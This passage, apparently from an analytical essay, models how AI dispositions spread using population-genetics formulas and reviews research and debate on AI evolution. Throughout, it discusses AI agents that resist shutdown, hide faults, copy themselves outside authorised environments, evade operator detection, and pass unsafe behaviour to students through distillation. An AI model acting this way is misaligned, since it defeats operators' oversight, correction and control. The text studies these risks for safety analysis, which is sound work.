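Cadotte compares the odds formula with a finite population using the *Wright–Fisher model*, in which every generation consists entirely of new copies of randomly drawn parents. Cadotte proves that a favoured variant's expected share is never higher than the formula's figure, whatever the population size.

Chance lowers the average share a faster-growing variant reaches in the next generation, because good luck raises that share by less than bad luck reduces it. Suppose a variant with twice the usual growth factor has a share of 50 percent. The formula gives it a share of 66.7 percent after one generation. If chance has instead moved its starting share to either 25 or 75 percent, with equal probability, its next share will be 40 or 85.7 percent, for an average of 62.9 percent.

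The gap can be large. In Cadotte's population of two agents, the favoured variant eventually takes over in four cases out of five, whereas under the formula its share approaches 100 percent. With the risks from the earlier example (0.01 and 0.51 per opportunity), the long-run average risk is 0.41, compared with 0.51 under the formula.

Even in a large population, the formula overestimates the carriers' expected share if they start as a single agent. With a million agents and a 5 percent advantage, it gives a share of one half in period 283, but the expected share is only about 8 percent. In roughly nine cases out of ten, no carriers are left by then. In the rest, they make up about four-fifths of the population on average.

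An operator who uses the odds formula for a favoured disposition overestimates its expected share, which errs on the side of caution. For a disadvantaged disposition, Cadotte's inequality is reversed, and the formula underestimates the expected share. Neither result limits the worst case, because the outcome in a real population can differ from the average.

### How many independent lineages an AI population has

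All the calculations so far assume that members' fates are independent, but a million instances of one model run on the same weights, and the developer can retire them all with one decision. A thousand independent carriers with a 1 percent advantage have about a 2 in a billion chance of all dying out. If all thousand instead run on one model that the developer has a 5 percent chance of withdrawing this period, their chance of dying out this period alone is at least 5 percent.

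The number of origins shrinks in the same way. If one training run gives a model the disposition, it may appear in a million instances, but that is one origin. The 114 attempts would have to be separate training runs or edits, with separate fates afterwards. (Training may also keep producing new carriers, which adds attempts.)

Even if nobody retires the model, a price rise or a security scare can change the prospects of all its instances on the same day, making the trait's advantage swing at random. Kimura showed that large enough swings can eliminate a type that is favoured on average, even in a huge population, because they affect all its carriers together. In his example, the mean advantage is a tenth of its variance, as when the advantage averages 1 percent but typically swings by about 30 percentage points either way. Carriers that start at 1 percent of the population then take over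 only about 3 percent of the time.

Whether a small advantage matters therefore depends on where selection acts. Suppose, for illustration, that developers and customers choose among twelve model lineages. The dividing line 1/N is then about 8 percent, so chance largely determines what happens to a disposition with a 1 percent advantage. Even if the disposition spread to all twelve lineages, that would be very poor evidence that it had helped its carriers. Starting from one lineage, it would spread to all twelve 8.3 percent of the time with no advantage and 9.3 percent of the time with a 1 percent advantage.

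Suppose that selection acts among 100,000 agents with their own instruction files, as in OpenClaw, and that each owner decides separately what to keep and copy. A 1 percent advantage is then a thousand times the dividing line. If 114 owners independently write instructions that happen to produce a disposition with this advantage, the disposition has about a 90 percent chance of taking hold, assuming the number of copies follows a Poisson distribution, as Haldane did.

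Real agents of this kind probably fall between the two cases. Owners may start from the same popular template, and thousands of agents may rely on the same underlying model. Geneticists account for such dependence with an *effective population size*, the size of an idealised population that would drift as much as the real one. For AI agents, this size could be far smaller than the number of files, especially when the disposition comes from a shared model.

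## What happens when copies do not inherit the trait

The odds formula applies only if every copy of a carrier is also a carrier. This is false for most AI instances in commercial use, because companies start new instances from a master copy of the weights and instructions, not from surviving instances.

### Copies from a master

Suppose that one in a million newly started instances is a carrier, perhaps because an odd first task leads it to stall its own shutdown. A million instances are running. Each period, operators delete 50 percent of the ordinary instances and 45 percent of the carriers, as in the earlier example, and start about 500,000 new ones from the master. On average half a carrier arrives per period, so if C is the expected number of carriers,

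next C = 0.55 × C + 0.5.

The expected number of carriers, C, starts at 1 and rises to 1.05, 1.08, 1.09 and 1.10 over the next four steps. It stops rising when deletions match arrivals, at 0.45 × C = 0.5, or C = 1.11. The first gain is 5 percent, as the odds formula gives. After that, each gain is 55 percent of the one before, because carriers last longer but never produce more carriers. Their share of the population rises from 1 in a million to 1.11 in a million and stays there.

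The figure 1.11 is the ratio of the lifetimes in the earlier example, 2.22 periods for a carrier and 2 for an ordinary instance. If a carrier's risk of deletion were 1 percent per period, it would last 100 periods on average, and the share of carriers would settle at about 50 in a million. Carriers that operators could never delete would accumulate only as fast as the master produced them, and would take nearly 1.4 million periods to fill half of a population of fixed size. If operators also copied these carriers as often as other instances, they would fill half the population in 34 periods.

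Cadotte gives the general rule that if F carriers arrive each period and a fraction b of those present remain at the next count, the number of carriers approaches F/(1 − b). This is because each carrier stays for 1/(1 − b) periods on average.

Many real populations mix the two ways of making agents. Suppose a fraction φ of new agents are copies of running agents, chosen regardless of whether they carry the disposition, and the rest come from the master. A carrier's growth factor is then 0.55 + 0.5φ, which exceeds 1 only if φ is above 0.9. With an advantage this small, persistence compounds only if operators make more than nine in ten new agents by copying survivors. An owner who puts an OpenClaw agent's files on a second server is copying a survivor. A company that adds chatbot instances to meet demand makes them from the master, so the disposition can pass on only if the company trains its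 next master on records of what the running instances did, and then only at the slower pace of new releases.

### How much loss a trait can withstand

When some but not all copies of a carrier lack the disposition, the loss rate u is between 0 (exact copying) and 1 (no inheritance).

Suppose for now that copies replace every agent each period. For every member that a non-carrier leaves, a carrier leaves 1 + s, and a fraction 1 − u of those are carriers. While carriers are rare, their numbers relative to everyone else therefore change by a factor of (1 + s)(1 − u) per period. The disposition spreads only if

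(1 + s)(1 − u) > 1, or equivalently u < s/(1 + s).

At s = 0.05 the limit is 0.05/1.05, about 4.8 percent, so a disposition that gives its carriers 5 percent more copies disappears if retraining removes it from one copy in twenty.

Below that limit, the disposition spreads but doesn't take over completely, since carriers keep producing non-carriers. If p is the carriers' share, the next share is

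next p = (1 + s)(1 − u) p / (1 + s p).

The share stops changing when 1 + sp equals (1 + s)(1 − u), which gives

p = 1 − u(1 + s)/s.

With a 5 percent advantage and a 2 percent loss rate, carriers end up as 58 percent of the population (1 − 0.02 × 1.05/0.05 = 0.58).

| Advantage per period (s) | Loss rate that stops the trait spreading | Loss rate that keeps it from passing one half |
|---|---|---|
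| 1% | 0.99% | 0.50% |
| 5% | 4.8% | 2.4% |
| 10% | 9.1% | 4.5% |
| 50% | 33% | 17% |
| 100% | 50% | 25% |

The trait can become dominant only if the loss rate stays below half the rate that would stop it from spreading altogether. Lower loss rates still slow its spread. With a growth advantage of s = 0.05 and a loss rate of u = 0.02, carriers at first have an effective advantage of 2.9 percent, because 1.05 × 0.98 = 1.029. They need about 528 periods to grow from one in a million to one half of the population, compared with 283 without losses. The chance that a single carrier founds a lasting lineage falls from 9.4 percent to 5.6 percent, according to Haldane's equation with the smaller growth factor.

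These limits are stricter than necessary where many agents survive from one period to the next, because an agent keeps its disposition unless someone retrains it. If operators replace only half the population each period, a carrier's growth factor is 0.55 + 0.5(1 − u), and the disposition can persist at a loss rate u of up to 10 percent. (This is equivalent to the 90 percent threshold for φ, since a copy from the master counts as a copy that has lost the disposition.) At a 2 percent loss rate, the carriers' share would settle at 80 percent. If operators also retrain the agents they keep, the stricter limits apply.

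### The Price equation

The population geneticist George Price found a way to split any change in a population's average into a part due to selection and a part due to imperfect copying. Kenneth Harris, a neuroscientist at University College London, derives it on the way to a model of self-designing AIs: Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, gives a version for separate generations. In the notation used here it is

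change in average z = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E[w × Δz]/w̄.

Here z is any measurable property of a member, w is the member's growth factor, and w̄ is the population's average growth factor. Δz is the average z among a member's copies minus the member's own z. E is the average over the population, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when members with a high z tend to have a high w.

The covariance is the *selection term*, the change that would occur if every copy were perfect. The other part, the *transmission term*, adds up the differences between members and their copies, with more weight on members that leave more copies.

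If z is 1 for a carrier and 0 otherwise, the average of z is the share of carriers. The selection term is then s × p(1 − p)/(1 + sp), which is the change per period under perfect inheritance, and the transmission term is −u × p(1 + s)/(1 + sp). With s = 0.05 and u = 0.02 again, at a share of 10 percent, selection adds 0.45 percentage points per period and transmission removes 0.21, so the share grows. At 58 percent, selection adds 1.18 points and transmission removes 1.18, so the share stays constant.

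The equation is true of any population by definition, and it can't predict anything until someone supplies w and Δz. It is useful for deciding what to measure. If a disposition is spreading from one model generation to the next, a team could test whether carriers were copied more (selection) or whether training pushed every new model in the same direction (transmission). Only the first is natural selection, and the two have different remedies. The equation also handles copies that have a weaker version of the trait instead of lacking it, by letting z take values between 0 and 1.

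### When training keeps producing carriers

Transmission can also favour the disposition. Suppose operators dislike it, so carriers leave fewer copies, but training keeps creating new carriers. Let v be the fraction of non-carriers' copies that are carriers, and let d be the carriers' disadvantage, so that a carrier leaves 1 − d copies for every copy a non-carrier leaves.

In each period selection removes a fraction d of the carriers while training adds v times the non-carriers. While carriers are rare, these cancel when d × p = v, so the share settles near

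p = v/d.

If one copy in 10,000 turns out to be a carrier (v = 0.0001) and carriers have a 5 percent disadvantage (d = 0.05), carriers settle at about v/d, or 0.2 percent of the population. With a disadvantage of 1 percent they settle at 1 percent, and with 0.1 percent at 10 percent. If v is at least as large as d, carriers would fill the whole population even though selection worked against them throughout. If copies of carriers also lose the disposition at a rate u, the share is closer to v/(d + u).

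Geneticists call this mutation–selection balance, and it explains why harmful mutations persist in every species. For AI, it means that a small, steady share of carriers is not evidence that the disposition helps them. Rare accidents of training and mild disapproval by operators would together produce a share of 0.2 percent. A favoured trait could also be this rare early on, during the long period when its share barely rises, so distinguishing the two would require repeated counts.

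### A declining group that keeps growing

Counting carriers instead of measuring their share introduces another complication. Cadotte imagines a coding agent that is allowed to copy itself to work on large tasks in parallel. A small fraction of the copies start running outside the authorised environment, and monitoring shuts these down faster than they multiply. Cadotte writes H for the number of authorised agents and U for the unauthorised ones:

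next H = a × H

next U = b × U + c × H

Here a is above 1, b is below 1, and c is the number of unauthorised copies that each authorised agent produces per period. If U starts at zero, then after t periods

U = H₀ × c × (a^t − b^t)/(a − b),

where H₀ is the number of authorised agents at the start. Because b is below 1, b^t soon vanishes, and U grows at the same rate as H.

For example, suppose a population of one million authorised agents grows by 5 percent per period, one in a thousand of them produces an unauthorised copy each period, and the unauthorised group would shrink by 10 percent per period without these new copies. There are about 76,000 unauthorised agents after 50 periods and 877,000 after 100, even though each unauthorised lineage is dying out. Ecologists call this pattern source and sink, in which immigrants from one population sustain another.

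The unauthorised agents remain at about 0.67 percent of the authorised number, c/(a − b), so they aren't gaining on the authorised agents. This is reassuring if the danger is that a particular kind of agent becomes typical. It is less reassuring if each rogue agent can do damage by itself, because their count grew more than elevenfold between periods 50 and 100.

The formula can also be used to compare remedies. Halving the production rate c halves the unauthorised population at every date. Doubling the speed of removal, so that the population shrinks by 20 percent per period instead of 10, reduces the long-run population by only 40 percent. Cadotte also calculates total exposure, counting each unauthorised agent once for every period it exists, and finds that it is finite only if the total number of arrivals is finite. If arrivals decline in proportion to 1/t, the number of agents running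 at any time falls toward zero, but total exposure still grows without limit.

### What AI systems inherit from each other

All these results depend on the loss rate, which is close to zero for copied files but harder to estimate when people modify a model or train a new one on its output.

In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, the largest study of modified models, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) used the records of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face to build family trees, in which a fine-tuned model is the child of the model it came from. Some branches run to nearly 40 generations. The licence changed between parent and child in 15 percent of about 320,000 cases, and the kind of task the model performs changed in 23 percent.

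By the threshold formula, a disposition that people removed as often as they change licences would need an advantage of more than 17.6 percent per generation to spread, and one that changed as often as the task would need 30 percent. Without any advantage, a trait with a 15 percent loss rate would reach the end of a 40-generation branch about once in 660 times. But licences and tasks are labels on a web page. An uploader can change a licence by typing a word, while a behaviour changes only if the training affects it, so the true loss rate for a disposition could be far lower.

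In the family trees, two children of the same parent also resemble each other more than either resembles the parent. If copying errors were random, each child would be closer to the parent. Laufer and colleagues conclude that the changes have a direction, meaning that people who fine-tune models tend to alter the same things in the same way, for instance by dropping languages other than English. This suggests that the loss rate for a self-preserving disposition will be either very high or very low, depending on whether the usual kind of fine-tuning removes it.

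A disposition can also pass to a new model through *distillation*, in which developers train a student model on a teacher model's output. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that this can happen even when the output seems unrelated to the trait, and called the effect subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues repeated the experiment with open models in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). They told a teacher that it loved a certain animal, such as cats, and asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discarded every response that contained anything besides numbers and fine-tuned a student on 10,000 of the remaining responses. The student then named cats more often when asked about its favourite animal.

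The effect was fragile. It appeared when Nief and colleagues used LoRA, which trains a small add-on to the weights, and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the standing instructions. One student mentioned wolves in 98 percent of its answers under the instructions used in its training, and in 1 percent under different ones. A disposition that spread only in this way would have a loss rate near 100 percent whenever a developer changed the training method or rewrote the instructions.

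Experiments with richer data have found stronger inheritance. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) trained a teacher agent to delete files and accounts when milder options were available. They had it carry out harmless tasks such as listing directories, removed every record that mentioned deletion in any form, and trained students on the rest. On ambiguous tasks, students in the main experiment chose a destructive action first 35.5 percent of the time, compared with 1.2 percent for the same model without this training. Repeating the training with different random seeds gave rates from 8.8 to 59.8 percent. With that much variation, a single loss rate can't describe the process, and an operator who tests one student learns little about how others will behave.

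In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) tested whether a disposition could pass from one model family to another. They made two versions of one teacher model, one inclined to accept a risk of harming people to complete its task and one inclined to avoid that risk. Both versions answered ordinary science questions, and student models from other developers or an older model line learned only from the correct answers. In a test where business goals conflict with human safety, the cautious teacher avoided harm in 56 percent of scenarios and the other teacher in 25 percent. One student model avoided harm in 59 percent of scenarios after learning from the cautious teacher and in 31 percent after learning from the other. For another student model, the figures were 52 and 28 percent.

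The students thus kept about 88 and 75 percent of the difference between their teachers. If these results are treated loosely as loss rates of 12 and 25 percent, such a disposition would need an advantage of about 14 or 33 percent per generation to spread through distillation alone. Both figures favour inheritance because they come from the pairs with the largest effect. One of these students showed hardly any difference with a second family of teachers.

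Tang and Yen then tried to remove the disposition. Leaving out the 2 percent of words on which the two teachers would have diverged reduced the difference by 29 percent in one student and 59 percent in the other. Having another model paraphrase the answers didn't eliminate it. Later safety training, in which the student learns to prefer the safer of two answers, didn't eliminate it either, and evidently left most of the disposition in place in one model. The gap between students of the harm-accepting teacher and students of the unmodified one shrank from 15 percentage points to 13 for that model, and from 17 to 7 for the other.

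A teacher may not need to write anything to pass on bad behaviour. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment* (2026) reports that the behaviour passed on even when the teacher only scored text that the student had produced. The teacher determined the kinds of task on which the behaviour appeared, while how much of it the student picked up depended on the data. Students don't copy everything, though. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) finds that a coding agent used all of the action types of its teacher, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but shared only about a fifth of the teacher's characteristic patterns of tool use.

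The loss rate for self-preservation is unknown. Tang and Yen, Dang and colleagues, and Nief and colleagues all tested other traits, and each followed a single step from teacher to student. In all three studies, the students that showed the effect were trained by adjusting only small add-ons to the model. Training the whole model removed the effect that Nief and colleagues studied, but it is unknown whether it would also weaken the other two.

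### AIs that design their successors

A loss rate makes sense only if successors resemble their parents enough that each one either has the disposition or lacks it. An AI that designs its own successor might produce one that has little in common with it. Harris's model is meant for this case.

The model represents every possible program as a point on an infinite branching tree. The probability that a program designs a particular successor depends only on the program itself. Designs never recur, so a lineage never returns to an earlier program. People control each program's *fitness*, which is the amount of computing power they give to its descendants. Fitness is the growth factor here.

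A program's immediate fitness says little about its long-term success. Suppose AI A has a growth factor of 1.10 but designs successors that all have 0.95, while AI B and its successors have exactly 1. A's lineage is ahead for two generations and behind from the third onwards. Harris therefore follows the whole lineage. If Z(t) is the size of a program's lineage after t generations, starting from one unit, the *lineage exponent* is

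g = the limit of Z(t)^(1/t) as t grows.

A lineage's exponent is its long-run average growth factor per generation, which is 0.95 for A and 1 for B. The average is a geometric mean, since growth factors multiply from one generation to the next. A successor's exponent can never exceed its ancestor's, because the successor's lineage is part of the ancestor's.

A trait's exponent can be defined in the same way, by counting all the programs that have the trait. Some growth rates never converge, so Harris uses an upper exponent for the fastest long-run growth and a lower one for the slowest. Under the *takeover criterion*, a trait's share approaches 100 percent if the lower exponent of programs with the trait exceeds the upper exponent of programs without it. The proof restates the odds formula. If carriers eventually grow by a factor of at least 1.05 per generation and other programs by at most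 1, the odds after t generations are at least a constant times 1.05^t.

A trait's exponent includes programs whose parents lacked the trait, such as a shutdown-resisting successor designed by an ordinary AI. In Cadotte's example, the unauthorised agents' own lineages shrink by 10 percent per period, but authorised agents keep producing new ones, so both groups have an exponent of 1.05. With equal exponents, the criterion predicts no takeover, and none occurs.

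#### Why fitness need not rise

Fisher proved that selection alone always raises a population's average fitness, as long as individuals differ in fitness and copies are exact. This follows from the Price equation when the trait is fitness. The selection term is then the variance of fitness divided by mean fitness, which can't be negative, and the transmission term is zero because copies are exact.

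When copying is inexact, the transmission term can outweigh the selection term. Harris gives an extreme example in which every AI designs exactly one kind of successor. All programs then belong to a single line of descent, so there are no competing variants for selection to act on, and fitness can change in any direction as the designs change, even falling to zero. Biology has a milder version called the survival of the flattest. A very fit type whose offspring are mostly defective can lose to a less fit type whose offspring are nearly as good as their parents. Experiments with viruses have shown this effect. If carriers of a trait have a 5 percent growth advantage but 10 percent of their copies lose the trait, the carriers' growth factor is 1.05 × 0.90 = 0.945, compared with 1 for non-carriers.

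Fitness rises to its maximum under a condition Harris calls *η-locking*. Every program must have at least a fixed probability η of producing a locked copy, which has the same fitness and produces only exact copies of itself. If the fitness of reachable programs also has an upper limit, almost the entire population eventually has a fitness close to that limit.

The probability of producing a locked copy can be tiny. Suppose an AI has a growth factor of 1.05, 1 percent of its successors are locked copies and the other 99 percent are useless. The number of locked copies still grows by 5 percent per generation. The lineage is a hundred times smaller than it would be with perfect inheritance, which puts it about 94 generations behind (ln 100/ln 1.05), but the delay doesn't grow. A weaker condition, that each program has some chance of designing a successor at least as fit as itself, only guarantees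 a minimum long-run growth rate, and average fitness may rise and fall forever. If fitness has no upper limit, a large share of unfit programs can keep reappearing even with locking.

Harris applies the result to deception. If people reward AIs both for being useful and for appearing useful, if the two contributions add up, and if they pass to successors independently, then locking drives both to their maximum. The same argument would apply to a self-preserving disposition that gave its carriers extra successors regardless of their usefulness. But the argument depends heavily on the assumption of independence, and an AI clever enough to design a better successor might well also notice and remove a trait that its operators dislike, or hide one that they would remove.

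The model leaves out communication between AIs, the merging of two designs, and any response by AIs or people to how the population is developing. It also gives long-run limits but not how long the population takes to reach them. An archived model file that anybody can run again unchanged is already something like a locked copy. In Harris's model such a file would keep its fitness forever, but a real one keeps it only while people keep giving it computing power.

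## Whether self-preservation helps an AI agent to be kept or copied

The calculations so far took the advantage, s, as given, but philosophers, biologists and AI researchers still disagree about its sign.

Nobody disputes that doing good work makes an AI agent more likely to be kept running. The disagreement is about whether tendencies that owners would not choose if they could see them, such as resisting shutdown, hiding faults from testers or making unauthorised copies, also do.

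### Whether people act as breeders

Hendrycks's argument that competition favours selfish AIs implies that s is positive for these tendencies, and that fiercer competition makes it larger.

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine* that the outcome depends on who controls reproduction. Dogs satisfy all of Lewontin's principles, yet many breeds are meek and obedient because people killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding. Developers likewise decide which AI systems to release, copy and withdraw, and Boudry and Friederich expect developers to weed out any that seem selfish or deceitful. On this view s is negative, but it becomes positive if AIs "go feral", meaning they copy themselves without human supervision.

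Boudry and Friederich stress that domesticated doesn't mean safe. Some people breed dogs for fighting, and an army might want a weapon that keeps running while the enemy tries to disable it. That army would deliberately favour carriers, making s positive. *Instrumental succession* describes a milder case, in which the people who run AI systems have their own reasons to protect them from attack, unauthorised access and termination. If this protection covers carriers and non-carriers alike, it raises both growth factors and leaves s almost unchanged.

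Boudry and Friederich cite older technologies as evidence that competition can favour safety. Flying became safer while airlines competed for passengers, and the security failures behind the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer. They concede that AI is harder to regulate, because engineers can list the main ways a reactor fails, while a general-purpose AI can cause harm in many more ways and its makers don't fully understand how it works. The airline example also depends on passengers hearing about crashes, whereas a tendency to resist shutdown may go unnoticed until somebody tries to shut the agent down.

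So the sign of s depends partly on how often operators notice. Suppose they notice a fraction h of the carriers each period and delete them before anyone copies them. The carrier in the earlier example has a growth factor of 1.05 when nobody notices it, against 1 for a non-carrier, so

s = 1.05 × (1 − h) − 1.

The catch rate h lowers the growth factor just as the loss rate did, so s is again positive only if the rate is below 4.8 percent. If operators catch one carrier in ten per period, s is −5.5 percent, and if they catch one in fifty, it is +2.9 percent. Hendrycks could therefore be right about careless operators, and Boudry and Friederich about careful ones.

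### Breeder and ecosystem settings

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher, make a similar distinction in *Evolvable AI*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in April 2026. They distinguish *breeder* scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from *ecosystem* scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment and people gradually lose control. They argue that selfish copying in ecosystems reliably leads to cheating, parasitism and deception, even among very simple programs. One of their examples is Tierra, a simulation whose digital organisms copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time.

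They also think current research is moving towards the ecosystem end. They cite the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which a language model writes new versions of coding agents and the more successful versions become parents. Boudry objects in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that people still chose the two coding benchmarks that largely determine which agents reproduce. In such a system, resistance to shutdown affects reproduction only if it changes the benchmark score.

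Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, find the distinction useful but hard to base regulation on until it can be measured. One possible measure is the catch rate at which s changes sign. But that rate differs for every disposition, and operators can't calculate it without knowing how many carriers they missed.

#### Breeding for intelligence

Müller and colleagues' main objection to the comparison with dogs and cattle is that farmers bred for traits such as fur colour or the taste of milk, which don't help an animal escape control. AI developers select for intelligence, which might help an AI do so. Boudry answers that chess programs have far surpassed the best human players without becoming any harder to control.

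Intelligence could help a self-preserving disposition in two ways. One is weak, because an association with capability raises the disposition's share of the population only once and only slightly. Suppose 60 percent of agents with the disposition (carriers) are highly capable, compared with 50 percent of other agents, and operators prefer capable agents whatever their other traits. If carriers start at 1 percent of the population, they make up 1.2 percent of the capable agents. Once capable agents have displaced the rest, carriers make up 1.2 percent of the whole population and stay at that share.

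The other way is for intelligence to lower h. If more capable carriers are caught 2 percent of the time instead of 10, s rises from −5.5 percent to +2.9 percent, and that gain compounds. Chess programs are weak evidence against this because, unlike an agent that can read its owner's email and edit its own files, they have no way to influence whether their owners keep them.

Boudry and Friederich accept that an intelligent agent that was already somewhat selfish might work out what its selectors want and hide its motives, but they object that this presupposes the selfishness it is supposed to explain. That is a fair objection to a theory of where selfish AIs come from. It has less force against the calculation here, which starts from a few existing carriers, perhaps produced by an accident of training, and determines only whether they increase. Boudry and Friederich also argue that a Darwinian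 story needs selfishness to build up over many generations without provoking an effective response from the designers. Existing carriers can spread without getting more selfish, but the designers' response can still make s negative.

#### Judging agents by their behaviour

Boudry, who also wrote the Quillette essay, summarised his case in a PNAS comment in July 2026. He called the estimate of how near AI is to a dangerous Darwinian regime overstated. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry replied in *Reply to Boudry* (2026) that breeding can go wrong even under human control. Evaluators will have to judge complex systems by their outward behaviour, so they can easily miss rare catastrophic failures.

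Tests can miss rare failures. If an agent does something dangerous in one task out of 10,000, a test of 1,000 tasks will find nothing 90 percent of the time. Boudry's later essay *What Does AI Want?* points out that breeders worked from outward traits for millennia without knowing any genetics. But *The Selfish Machine* itself mentions potato varieties that turned poisonous when a dormant gene became active again. Breeders could deal with a bad potato after the first people fell ill. Whether responding after the first harm is good enough for AI depends on how much harm an agent can do before anyone withdraws it.

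### Many selectors

Müller and colleagues also object that Boudry and Friederich largely assume a central authority that controls copying. Where model weights are open and people share agent templates, copying is easy, and users, hobbyists and competitors all select among agents. They think this resembles an ecosystem more than controlled breeding. Boudry replies that dog breeds and medieval crops also came from thousands of independent breeders. If anything, he argues, the breeders' varied tastes make it less likely that one type will dominate everywhere.

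Who is right depends on how freely agents move between owners. Suppose a tenth of owners like a disposition, and its carriers have a growth factor of 1.60 with those owners and 0.95 with the rest, while non-carriers have a growth factor of 1 with everyone. If copies stay with the same kind of owner and the number of agents with each kind stays constant, carriers take over one tenth of the population and die out in the rest, so their share stops at 10 percent.

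If copies instead go to random owners every period, a carrier's expected growth factor is

0.1 × 1.60 + 0.9 × 0.95 = 1.015.

The disposition then spreads through the whole population, even though nine in ten owners select against it. Public template libraries and popular shared instruction files make this second case more likely, because an agent that does well with one owner can soon be running for thousands of other people.

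Selection can also act on the same agent at several stages. In Müller and colleagues' example, a company selects for docility, but platforms later select for engagement or the ability to get past filters. The effects of successive stages multiply. If a developer passes on carriers at 0.90 times the rate of other agents, and platforms then copy them at 1.20 times the rate, the overall factor is 1.08 and s is +8 percent. If platforms copy them at only 1.05 times the rate, the factor is 0.945 and s is −5.5 percent. A developer therefore can't determine the sign of s from its own tests without knowing what customers do afterwards.

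Boudry grants that this happens but describes it as breeding by people with bad motives, comparable to tobacco companies designing cigarettes to be addictive. Those motives matter for deciding who is responsible, but the growth of the odds depends on how many copies people make, not why they make them.

### When removal is imperfect

The biologists also warn that any attempt to control reproduction will select most strongly for traits that enable escape from that control, unless the control is perfect, according to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a press release from one of their institutes, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. They compare this to antibiotic resistance.

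Suppose operators catch 50 percent of ordinary carriers per period but only 10 percent of a more evasive kind, and that both kinds have a growth factor of 1.05 when uncaught. After accounting for those caught, the growth factors are 0.525 and 0.945. If 10 of the initial 1,000 carriers are evasive, about 7 carriers remain after ten periods, and 78 percent of those are evasive. The warning is correct that most of the remaining carriers are evasive, but the evasive carriers are also dying out, though more slowly than the ordinary ones.

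The comparison with antibiotics fails here because an antibiotic kills every susceptible bacterium and leaves the space to resistant ones, whereas a search for agents that resist shutdown spares ordinary agents, which then fill the space. The evasive carriers become more common relative to ordinary agents only if operators catch them less than 4.8 percent of the time. That could still happen, because variants that are harder to catch may keep appearing.

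Once agents copy themselves outside anyone's control, the antibiotic comparison fits much better. Defenders then try to remove every such agent, and any kind whose growth factor stays above 1 despite their efforts will persist. Boudry agrees that such agents would be very hard to eradicate. Müller and colleagues want human control of AI reproduction to be absolute and complete. That makes sense for preventing this situation, but it is stricter than necessary for keeping a disposition rare among agents whose copying people still control.

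The two sides also disagree about what to do while s is unknown. Müller and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle and want regulators to plan for the worst outcomes within the range of expert opinion. Boudry thinks the principle leaves out the harm done by forgoing a technology. He blames it for tens of thousands of early deaths from air pollution, caused by burning fossil fuels in place of nuclear power. He nevertheless supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents into the wild, so the practical disagreement is mainly about agents that people still choose and copy.

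### What behavioural tests measure

Tests of AI behaviour could narrow the range of plausible values for s, but their results would first have to be converted in several steps. Müller and colleagues cite X. Pan and colleagues (2025) on AI systems that replicated themselves without an explicit prompt, and A. Air and colleagues (2026) on models that exploited security flaws to make unauthorised copies. Both findings concern the ability to copy, but an unauthorised copy adds to the growth factor only if it keeps running. That requires computing power that somebody either pays for or doesn't notice is being used.

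A test of resistance to shutdown would give the rate at which a model resists in a staged situation. To turn that into an advantage, use the earlier formula for a benefit that lies in survival alone: s equals the fraction of deletions avoided times the fraction of agents deleted per period. For illustration, suppose that

- the model resists in 40 percent of tests;
- only one real deletion in 1,000 resembles the test, in that the agent learns of the shutdown and has the means to interfere;
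- half of the attempts succeed.

The agent then avoids 0.40 × 0.001 × 0.5 = 0.0002 of deletions. If operators delete half of the agents each period, s is 0.0001, and carriers that start at one in a thousand agents need about 69,000 periods to reach half the population. An alarming test result can therefore come with a negligible advantage. The advantage could be much larger if agents routinely managed their own servers, because the second factor might then be close to 1 instead of 0.001.

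Boudry doubts that the staged situations measure a stable disposition. He argues that language models continue stories, so a model in a scene about a rogue AI writes what a rogue AI would do, just as it will declare its love in a romance. His argument is a reason to expect the rate to vary with the scene. The arithmetic is the same even if an agent that blocks its own shutdown is playing a part, provided that it and its copies play the same part in real use.

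#### Why a test rate is not a starting share

A test rate of 1 percent is also easy to mistake for a starting share of 1 percent. Suppose every agent in a population resists shutdown 1 percent of the time. Some agents survive because they happened to resist, but they and their copies still resist only 1 percent of the time. All agents have the same growth factor, so the covariance between the trait and the growth factor in the Price equation is zero, and the rate stays at 1 percent in every period.

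Now suppose that 1 percent of agents always resist and the rest never do. A test of randomly chosen agents finds the same 1 percent rate of resistance. But here the disposition belongs to particular agents, so their share of the population can grow. With a growth advantage of 5 percent per period, they reach half of the population in 94 periods.

Repeated tests of the same agents would distinguish the two cases. With 1,000 agents and 20 tests each, both cases produce about 200 instances of resistance, so an average over all tests can't tell them apart. In the first, around 182 different agents resist at least once, and only about 17 of them more than once. In the second, the same 10 agents resist every time.

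Real populations may lie in between. Suppose half the agents resist deletion 0.5 percent of the time, the other half resist 1.5 percent of the time, and both always succeed when they resist. The second half then avoid one more deletion in a hundred. If half the population is deleted each period, their advantage is about 0.5 percent. Selection would slowly raise the average rate of resistance from 1 percent towards 1.5 percent, but no higher until training or editing produced a variant that resists more often.

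A uniform 1 percent rate of resistance can matter in one way. If an agent that resists records the episode in its saved notes, and those notes make it and its copies resist again, the episode creates a new carrier. The 1 percent then helps determine v, the rate at which new carriers appear, rather than their initial share.

#### Retraining and deployment

Boudry argues that deceptive behaviour currently lowers an AI's fitness, because laboratories respond by retraining the model and selecting against the behaviour in later releases. He cites Will Rinehart's observation that models now score better on alignment tests. This only weakly supports a negative s or a high loss rate, because general alignment scores cover much more than self-preservation and can also improve when more agents recognise the test. Müller and colleagues claim that hidden triggers (inputs that set off otherwise dormant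 behaviour) already persist through ordinary safety measures, but Boudry notes that they cite no source.

In the later essay he goes further and says that a deployed model has nothing to gain by deceiving anyone, since its future copying doesn't depend on whether the deception works. That makes s zero. This fits chatbot instances that a company starts from a master copy, but it fits poorly for an agent whose owner relies partly on the agent's reports about its own work when deciding whether to keep its files and put them on a second server.

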